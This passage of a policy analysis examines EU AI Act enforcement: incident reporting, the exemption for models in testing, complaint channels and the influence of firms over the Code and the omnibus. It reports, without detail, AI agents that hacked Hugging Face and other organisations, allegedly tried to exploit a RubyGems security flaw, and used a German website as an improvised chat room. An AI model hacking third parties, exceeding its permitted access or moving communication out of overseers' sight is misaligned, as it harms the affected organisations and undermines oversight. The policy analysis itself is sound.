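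The AI Office could not have done much more in July, because its power to compel answers began on 2 August. On 1 August, Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026) reported that the Commission was discussing cybersecurity with OpenAI and Anthropic. Senior officials had also said publicly that developers should have tools to monitor their systems for security risks, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems* (2026).

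The reporting rule worked in the sense that OpenAI informed the regulator. But the victim had discovered and announced the attack, so OpenAI could hardly have kept its part secret for long. This was an easier test of the rule than an incident that nobody else had noticed.

### Incidents that OpenAI did not report

Two less serious cases came closer to that harder test. In September, independent security researchers revealed that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software library, in May, and alleged that the agents had tried to exploit a newly discovered security flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the library for harmless tasks and to fetch public information, and that it could not confirm the allegation. In the other case, OpenAI's agents used a German-language website as an improvised chat room.

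OpenAI did not file a formal incident report on either, according to Euractiv. The AI Office knew about the RubyGems case and was in contact with the company. The Act requires reports only of "serious" incidents and does not make the threshold clear, so the lack of a report does not establish that OpenAI broke the rules. Euractiv suggested that OpenAI might be reading the duty narrowly.

If the reporting duty is read narrowly, the regulator depends on outsiders to discover warning signs. The third draft of the Code would have required companies to report near-misses, arguably including failed attempts to exploit a security flaw, but the final text does not. The RubyGems case therefore shows what the AI Office may have lost when the drafters narrowed the duty.

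To encourage reporting, the Commission published a template for serious incidents and made clear that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains. In early September it urged developers to take reporting seriously. Later that month, OpenAI announced an internal framework for faster reporting and gave further examples of models acting unexpectedly.

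### Models that are still in testing

Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act applied to the incidents, Constantin (2026) reported in *'AI must remain under human direction'*. The Act's definition of a GPAI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. In the Huxiu article, the legal commentator Zhang Ying treats this exclusion as a structural gap, because a model can do serious damage during testing and its developer may never intend to sell it.

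There are also good arguments that the Act applies to a model before release. A provider must notify the Commission when it learns that a model it is developing will cross the threshold for systemic risk, and much of the Safety and Security chapter concerns work before release. These rules would achieve little if the Act did not apply until a model was on the market. A company could answer that the rules cover only models it plans to release, which would still exclude a model built purely for internal use.

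The dispute may matter less for the Hugging Face incident, because one of the two models was OpenAI's flagship, not a prototype. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. If the same thing happened with only an unreleased model, a company would have a stronger argument for not reporting it.

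The Code can't close this gap completely, because the Commission can fine a signatory only for breaking the Act. A signatory could still report such an incident voluntarily, or because it reads its commitments broadly.

### Complaints and whistleblowing

The AI Office doesn't have to rely only on companies' reports, because it has three channels for outsiders and insiders.

| Channel | Who can use it | What it covers | Anonymous? |
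|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint Tool | Any person or organisation | Breaches by providers of AI systems that the Office supervises | No |
| Downstream channel | Companies that build AI systems on somebody else's GPAI model | Breaches of the model provider's duties | No |
| Whistleblower Tool | People who work with a provider | Breaches by providers of GPAI models and some AI systems | Yes, if they wish |

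The Office asks people using the general tool for their names so that it can check whether they are entitled to complain, according to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*. A company using the downstream channel must also identify itself, which could discourage a small business that depends on the model it wants to complain about.

The downstream channel is the most direct route for complaints about GPAI models. According to the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), the channel covers Articles 53 to 55. For example, a company that builds a tutoring app on a model could complain if the developer refused to explain the model's limits. It is less clear where a publisher that doesn't build products on the model should complain about a missing training summary.

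The whistleblower tool predates the enforcement powers. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) reports that the Commission launched it in late November 2025 for employees, contractors, shareholders and managers. The tool may be the best source on problems inside a test environment, which customers never see. The Office keeps reports from all three channels confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether any have led to a request for information.

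### Guidance on who is responsible for risk

On 28 October 2026, the European Commission published its report on Commitment 8, the Code's rules on responsibility for risk within a company. It explains that a signatory must divide four roles among its people: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring those who manage it, and checking that the whole process works. These roles might go to a board committee, the head of a research team, a risk officer and the auditors. The signatory must describe this arrangement in its Safety and Security Framework and give those people enough staff, money, information and computing power.

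The report also compares these measures with good practice in other safety-critical industries. After an incident in testing, the AI Office could look up who was responsible for the risk and ask whether that person had the information and authority to stop the test.

However, the report came out almost three months after enforcement began, when signatories had already written their frameworks. It is also a research report whose advice isn't binding, so a signatory could divide the work differently if it could explain why.

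### No proceeding or fine by early December

On 6 December, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission was still assessing the two companies' answers. Citing Bloomberg, Stanciuc wrote that formal investigations into the attacks on Hugging Face and three other organisations could begin as early as December. Several headlines in October had already described the AI Office as "investigating" the companies, but a request for information only gathers evidence, without alleging a breach.

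Four months without a fine is not unusual. Christoph compares the AI Act with the Digital Services Act, whose duties for the largest platforms began in August 2023. The Commission opened a case against X within months and later opened cases against TikTok and Meta, but it imposed no fines in the first year. By that standard, a formal case against OpenAI or Anthropic around the end of 2026 would be reasonably quick.

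The Commission faces opposing pressures. Researchers and campaigners, including SaferAI, wrote to it before August, asking it to use its powers "with confidence and resolve". Touzet thought the first three to six months would probably shape enforcement for years. Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies after the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under the Digital Markets Act. Fines against OpenAI or Anthropic could provoke a similar reaction, though there is no direct evidence that this risk has slowed the AI Office.

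There have been no fines yet, so nobody can tell whether following the Code reduces them. The AI Office's ability to evaluate a frontier model is also untested in public. Until August 2027, the Office cannot enforce the duties for models that were already on sale before August 2025, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

A formal case could settle whether the Act covers models in testing, especially if a company challenged the decision at the Court of Justice. But if the Commission accepts binding commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, the question could stay open until the next incident.

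## Whether firms held a veto

A veto is the power to stop a rule from taking effect, not just to soften or delay it. In *Decision Making in Political Systems* (1995), the political scientist George Tsebelis defined a "veto player" as a person or body that must agree before the status quo can change. Veto players can be institutions, such as a chamber of parliament, or parties in a governing coalition.

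By this definition, no company held a veto over the AI Act or the Code. Amending the Act requires the agreement of the Commission, Parliament and the Council. No national government could block an amendment alone, because the Council decides such laws by qualified majority. The chairs could finish the Code, and the Commission and the AI Board could find it adequate, even if no company signed it.

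Veto players can block changes to existing law, but from 2024 existing law already required the GPAI duties to begin on 2 August 2025. Companies that wanted a pause therefore needed three EU institutions to act, any of which could have blocked it.

### Power without a veto

In 1977 the political scientist Charles Lindblom described another kind of power, which he called the privileged position of business. Companies decide where to invest and whom to employ. Governments need investment and jobs, so officials consider what companies want even when nobody lobbies them. Blokland's *Politics is no Match for Business* illustrates this with the German state of Brandenburg's dealings with Elon Musk, whose company Tesla opened a factory there.

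Political scientists call this structural power and contrast it with the instrumental power that companies exercise through lobbying or donations. Babic, Huijzer and colleagues (2022) explain in their review of the debate, *How does business power operate?*, that structural power is greater when a company can leave cheaply and officials believe that it might. They also discuss an argument by the political scientists Hacker and Pierson that the prospect of lost investment is only a signal, which can put a subject on a government's agenda but doesn't indicate which policy to choose.

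Business can also lose, as it did in 2018 when the Dutch government's plan to abolish a tax on dividends collapsed, even though abolition would have benefited several large multinationals. In *Structural power and political science in the post-crisis era*, Culpepper (2015) noted that earlier scholars had struggled to explain how business could lose if states really depended on it. In *Structural Power and Contemporary Politics* (2016), he argued for studying how states and companies depend on each other, because companies need access to markets that states regulate.

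Meta's Joel Kaplan warned that regulatory over-reach would slow the release of frontier models in Europe, which was a mild threat to withhold them. But OpenAI called EU countries some of its top markets, so leaving would have been expensive, and Meta kept selling there.

Companies had four powers that fell short of a veto.

| Power | How a company uses it | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Withholding a signature | It declines the Code or one of its chapters | The Act's duties still apply |
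| Shaping a draft | It supplies arguments, wording and technical knowledge | The drafters decide, and other groups comment too |
| Delaying a date | It persuades the EU to amend the law | The Commission, Parliament and the Council must all agree |
| Wearing down enforcement | It answers slowly, disputes requests, goes to court or asks Washington for help | The Commission can fine companies that don't cooperate |

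A company can withhold its signature without anybody's help. For the other three, it depends on what officials, legislators or judges do.

There is little public evidence yet on whether companies have weakened enforcement of the GPAI rules, although the AI Office's small staff makes this a realistic risk. A case under the Digital Markets Act suggests how they might do so. According to LobbyControl's *The EU's 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026), Commission President Ursula von der Leyen intervened in March 2026 to postpone a €1 billion fine against Google, reportedly to avoid American retaliation. The Commission did announce an €890 million fine against Google under that law. If this was the same case, the intervention delayed the fine but did not prevent it.

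### The argument for a veto

Somebody who thinks that companies had a veto in practice, whatever the formal rules, could argue as follows:

1. A voluntary code is worthless unless the main developers sign it.
2. The drafters therefore had to write a text that those developers would accept.
3. When companies asked for a delay to the AI Act, they got one.
4. So companies decided which rules would take effect, and when.

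Shortly before the Code came out, Nemitz and Oueslati warned that companies could weaken it by threatening not to sign, which is a version of the first two steps of this argument.

### A code without signatures

Meta refused to sign the Code, and two weeks later the Commission and the AI Board found it adequate anyway. But Meta was the only large American developer to have refused the whole Code at that point. If OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft had also refused, the Code would have lost most of the companies it was written for.

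A joint refusal to sign could have done real damage to the Code, but Articles 53 and 55 of the AI Act would still have applied to every company. Each would have had to prove compliance in its own way, and the AI Office would have had to assess each method separately. The public would have lost the Code's more specific promises, such as fixed deadlines for incident reports and independent testing before most major releases.

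The Commission could respond to a boycott, but commentators disagree about how strongly. Nemitz and Oueslati wrote that if the large companies stayed out, the Commission would have to propose alternative rules. *The AI Act's GPAI Code*, a legal analysis from early 2025, points out that the Commission may write common rules if the AI Office finds a code inadequate, but doesn't have to. This reading is closer to the Act, which does not make a code inadequate just because nobody has signed it.

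The Commission's power to give the code general validity was potentially a stronger tool. The same analysis compares it to German labour law, under which the state can extend a wage agreement to employers who never signed it. The Commission never settled whether it could use the power to bind companies that had not signed the code, and the Digital Omnibus on AI removed the power in 2026. Companies considering refusal in July 2025 had to take that possibility seriously, but it is no longer a risk for signatories considering withdrawal.

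Nemitz and Oueslati also expected American courts to punish companies that refused to follow the Code. If a model caused harm that the Code's measures could have prevented, a judge might treat the developer's failure to follow them as negligence. This would give companies a reason to follow the Code that doesn't depend on EU enforcement. This is a prediction, and it evidently did not persuade Meta, which refused to sign.

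A boycott would also have been hard to organise. The providers had shown they could work together by coordinating their comments on the second draft, but any company that signed while the others refused would have had better relations with the regulator, and its competitors would have faced more questions. Mistral and OpenAI committed to signing within a day or so of publication, which ended any prospect of a united refusal.

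### What the drafters had to concede

The drafters wanted companies to sign, but they did not have to satisfy them on every point, because a company compares the whole Code with the cost of refusing. Suppose a developer would spend €10 million a year proving compliance on its own and €6 million following the Code. The drafters could add measures costing another €3 million a year, and the developer would still save money by signing.

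These figures are invented, but they show how the final text could keep provisions on outside testing and harmful manipulation that providers had opposed and still attract signatures. The second step of the argument is therefore too strong. The drafters had to keep the Code more attractive than the alternative, but that left them considerable room to include terms that providers opposed.

Structural power is harder to detect because it works partly through anticipation. If the chairs left out an idea because they expected OpenAI to reject it, no published draft would show this. Comparing drafts with lobby papers therefore misses any influence that companies had without making a request.

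Companies may also have had their largest success before drafting of the code began. Corporate Europe Observatory argues that technology companies had already weakened the Act during the final 36-hour negotiations in December 2023. It says the negotiators watered down most binding obligations on general-purpose AI and left important safeguards for fundamental rights and copyright to a voluntary code.

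*Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a legal paper, gives a less political explanation for the choice of a code. Legislators added general-purpose AI late and left its provisions vague, and the usual process for writing standards was too slow for the Act's timetable. Both explanations could be true, since a code could suit hurried legislators as well as companies. But even if lobbying was the main reason, companies had failed to keep Articles 53 and 55 out of the law.

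### Rival explanations for the delay

The third step of the argument is true only of the high-risk rules, and several causes other than companies' requests could have delayed those.

| Possible cause | What it explains well | What it does not explain |
|---|---|---|
| Late standards | Why the EU postponed the high-risk rules but not the GPAI rules, for which a Code existed | Why the Commission also tried to abolish duties that need no standard |
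| Unprepared governments | Why the EU spared the GPAI rules, which Brussels supervises | Why the delay had to last as long as 16 months |
| US trade pressure | Why the Commission might have become more willing to make concessions in 2025 | Why the rules for American model developers kept their dates |
| The Commission's competitiveness programme | Why the Commission loosened rules in many sectors at once | Why it left the GPAI duties alone |
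| Lobbying by companies | Why parts of the proposal resemble industry papers | Why companies that asked for a GPAI pause did not get one |

The standards really were late. The Commission had asked the European standards bodies to deliver them by April 2025 and then extended the deadline to August 2025, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service. The bodies missed both dates. The first harmonised standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, two months after the high-risk rules would have begun to apply, and the others were still unfinished. If the rules had not been delayed, companies would have had to start complying before any harmonised standard existed.

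But companies may have contributed to the delay in the standards, because they help to write them. Minutes from the standards committees could show whether companies slowed the work or simply found it difficult.

Legislators gave governments another year to set up regulatory sandboxes, which is evidence that governments were struggling. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) provides weaker evidence. It reports that only three of the 27 member states had designated both of the national authorities they needed by early 2025, but the rules on those authorities did not apply until August 2025, so most governments were not yet late.

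American pressure explains the outcome least well. The US government had attacked the Code and asked for a pause of the whole Act, but the EU adopted the Code and kept the GPAI dates. If Washington had determined the content of the omnibus, the rules for American model developers would likely have been among the first removed. American pressure may still have made the Commission more willing to reopen its digital laws, but nobody can measure that effect from the final text.

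The competitiveness programme accounts for that willingness even without pressure from AI companies. LobbyControl counts ten omnibus packages, which cover subjects as distant from AI as farming, chemicals and pesticides. Model developers can't have been responsible for those. Other industries lobbied for them, though, so this explanation doesn't rule out business power. Babic and colleagues describe a form of structural power in which officials come to see serving business as serving society. A Commission that treats lighter rules for companies as its main route to growth may be an example.

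Some governments had wanted lighter rules for years. Šitera and Eberle (2026), in *Deregulatory avant-garde?*, trace the omnibus to the D9+, a group of mostly small, open economies that includes Sweden, Finland and Czechia. Its members were asking for voluntary AI rules in 2020, two years before ChatGPT and five before Trump's second term. Šitera and Eberle therefore call the omnibus "a tipping point, not a turning point", when long-standing sceptics went on the offensive.

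Their account fits the public appeals for a delay, several of which came from smaller states. They also mention that the commissioners who presented the proposal came from small countries, but this is weak evidence, because commissioners do not represent their home governments. Their account is also not completely independent of American pressure, because Šitera and Eberle found that small states sometimes align with outside powers such as the US to pressure larger European ones.

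### Matching the proposal to industry papers

*How Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back of digital rights* (2026), by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, makes the most detailed case for company influence. The two groups compared the Commission's proposals with papers from technology companies and their trade associations. DigitalEurope, whose members include the largest American companies, had asked for the high-risk rules to start at least 12 months after the standards appeared. The Commission proposed that interval only for products, and its final dates did not depend on the standards.

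Dot Europe, another technology association, wanted companies to be free not to register systems that they judge exempt from the high-risk rules, and the Commission proposed the same. This example is more telling because late standards can't explain the proposal, since a company doesn't need a technical standard to fill in a registration form. Parliament and the Council then restored the duty in a lighter form, so the association's influence over the proposal did not give it control over the law.

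Even here, the similarity between firms' requests and the proposal doesn't prove that lobbying caused the change. The Commission was looking for paperwork to cut and could have chosen registration without firms' urging. The comparison also concentrates on requests that resemble the proposal, while a fair test would include those that failed. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl themselves thought insurers had been decisive in one change to data protection law, although technology companies also stood to gain from it.

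Internal Commission documents would be much better evidence. Successive drafts from September to November 2025, emails and meeting notes could show who proposed the delay and what reasons officials gave each other. Public statements are a poor substitute. On 29 October 2025, *Big Tech spending on Brussels lobbying hits record high, report claims* (Kroet, 2025) reported that the Commission said it was not considering a pause, but the Commission proposed one three weeks later.

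If the standards are ready in time and companies still ask for more delay in 2027, the late standards were probably not their main concern. According to LobbyControl, Meta has already called for a pause on implementing further digital laws, in a paper for Ireland's Council presidency where it wrote that the Digital Omnibus "falls significantly short".

### Lobbying money and meetings

Technology companies spend more on lobbying in Brussels than any other industry. Kroet, citing research by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, reported that their spending had risen by more than half in four years, to €151 million a year. LobbyControl's later figure of €73 million is lower because it covers only the 23 companies and associations with the largest budgets. The biggest spenders in finance declared €66.75 million, and in energy €52 million.

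Meta has the largest lobbying budget of any company, at more than €10 million, followed among technology companies by Amazon with €9 million, Apple with €8 million and Microsoft with €7 million. SOMO's *Innovation or irrelevance* puts the combined spending of these four and Google at over €35 million in 2025. The money covers lobbying on all EU laws, including those on competition and privacy, so nobody can tell how much went on the AI Act.

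The companies also declared these figures themselves. LobbyControl suspects that some large lobbies report too little, and it found at least 16 entries in the EU's register that looked implausibly high.

Meeting records show that AI was the most lobbied topic in the first half of 2025, according to MLex's *Tech lobby's expenditure in EU hit record high* (2025), which relays the same groups' analysis. The Code's last drafts and the campaign for a pause came in the same months. Digital Watch's *Big Tech ramps up Brussels lobbying as EU considers easing digital rules* reports 146 declared meetings with the Commission and 232 with members of the European Parliament, or about three every working day.

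Companies also had far more access than their critics while the Commission prepared the omnibus. LobbyControl counted 138 participants in five "reality check" workshops, including 114 from companies and nine from civil society. More generally, NGOs' share of meetings with commissioners' personal staff has fallen from 22% under the previous Commission to 16%.

Access can affect what officials know and which problems they notice, but it doesn't guarantee a firm the result it wants. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl reported 38 meetings between Meta and members of three right-wing groups since the 2024 European election, compared with one meeting with a far-right member in the previous term. Several of the 38 meetings concerned the omnibus. Yet most members of those groups abstained when Parliament voted on the AI law in June 2026, and it passed with votes from the centre and left.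 The abstainers may have wanted a looser law, but they did not get one.

Academic work on capture, in which regulators come to serve the companies they regulate, has a similar limit. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight* summarises research that identified 27 patterns of corporate capture in news articles about AI. The list helps people recognise the methods, but measuring their effect on the AI Act would require comparing what companies asked for, including the requests that failed, with what happened.

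### Which companies had influence

Firms had different priorities. Developers of advanced models cared most about the Code, copyright and the duties for general-purpose AI. Manufacturers, banks and other companies that use AI made up most of the signatories of the July 2025 letter. They cared more about changing the high-risk rules, and they got some of the changes they wanted.

PISM's *The Omnibus AI package weakens EU artificial intelligence regulation*, from a Polish research institute, concludes that this kind of deregulation benefits large American companies. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital and AI Omnibus* doubts that looser rules would mainly help European businesses, because foreign companies dominate the market. Both have a point about software, because if a German bank can postpone the high-risk requirements for a hiring program, the American company that supplies it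 gains too.

The argument is weaker for machinery, because many of the manufacturers that gained from its special treatment are European. Meta, the largest single spender, asked for a pause of the whole Act but got no change to its GPAI duties, so spending is a poor guide to who gained most.

Model developers had the most influence during the drafting of the Code, because the chairs needed their technical knowledge and wanted their signatures. Many industrial companies were better placed to change the Act, because they employ people across Europe and their governments vote in the Council. Model developers could support the same campaign, but they had less to offer a labour minister or a regional government worried about jobs.
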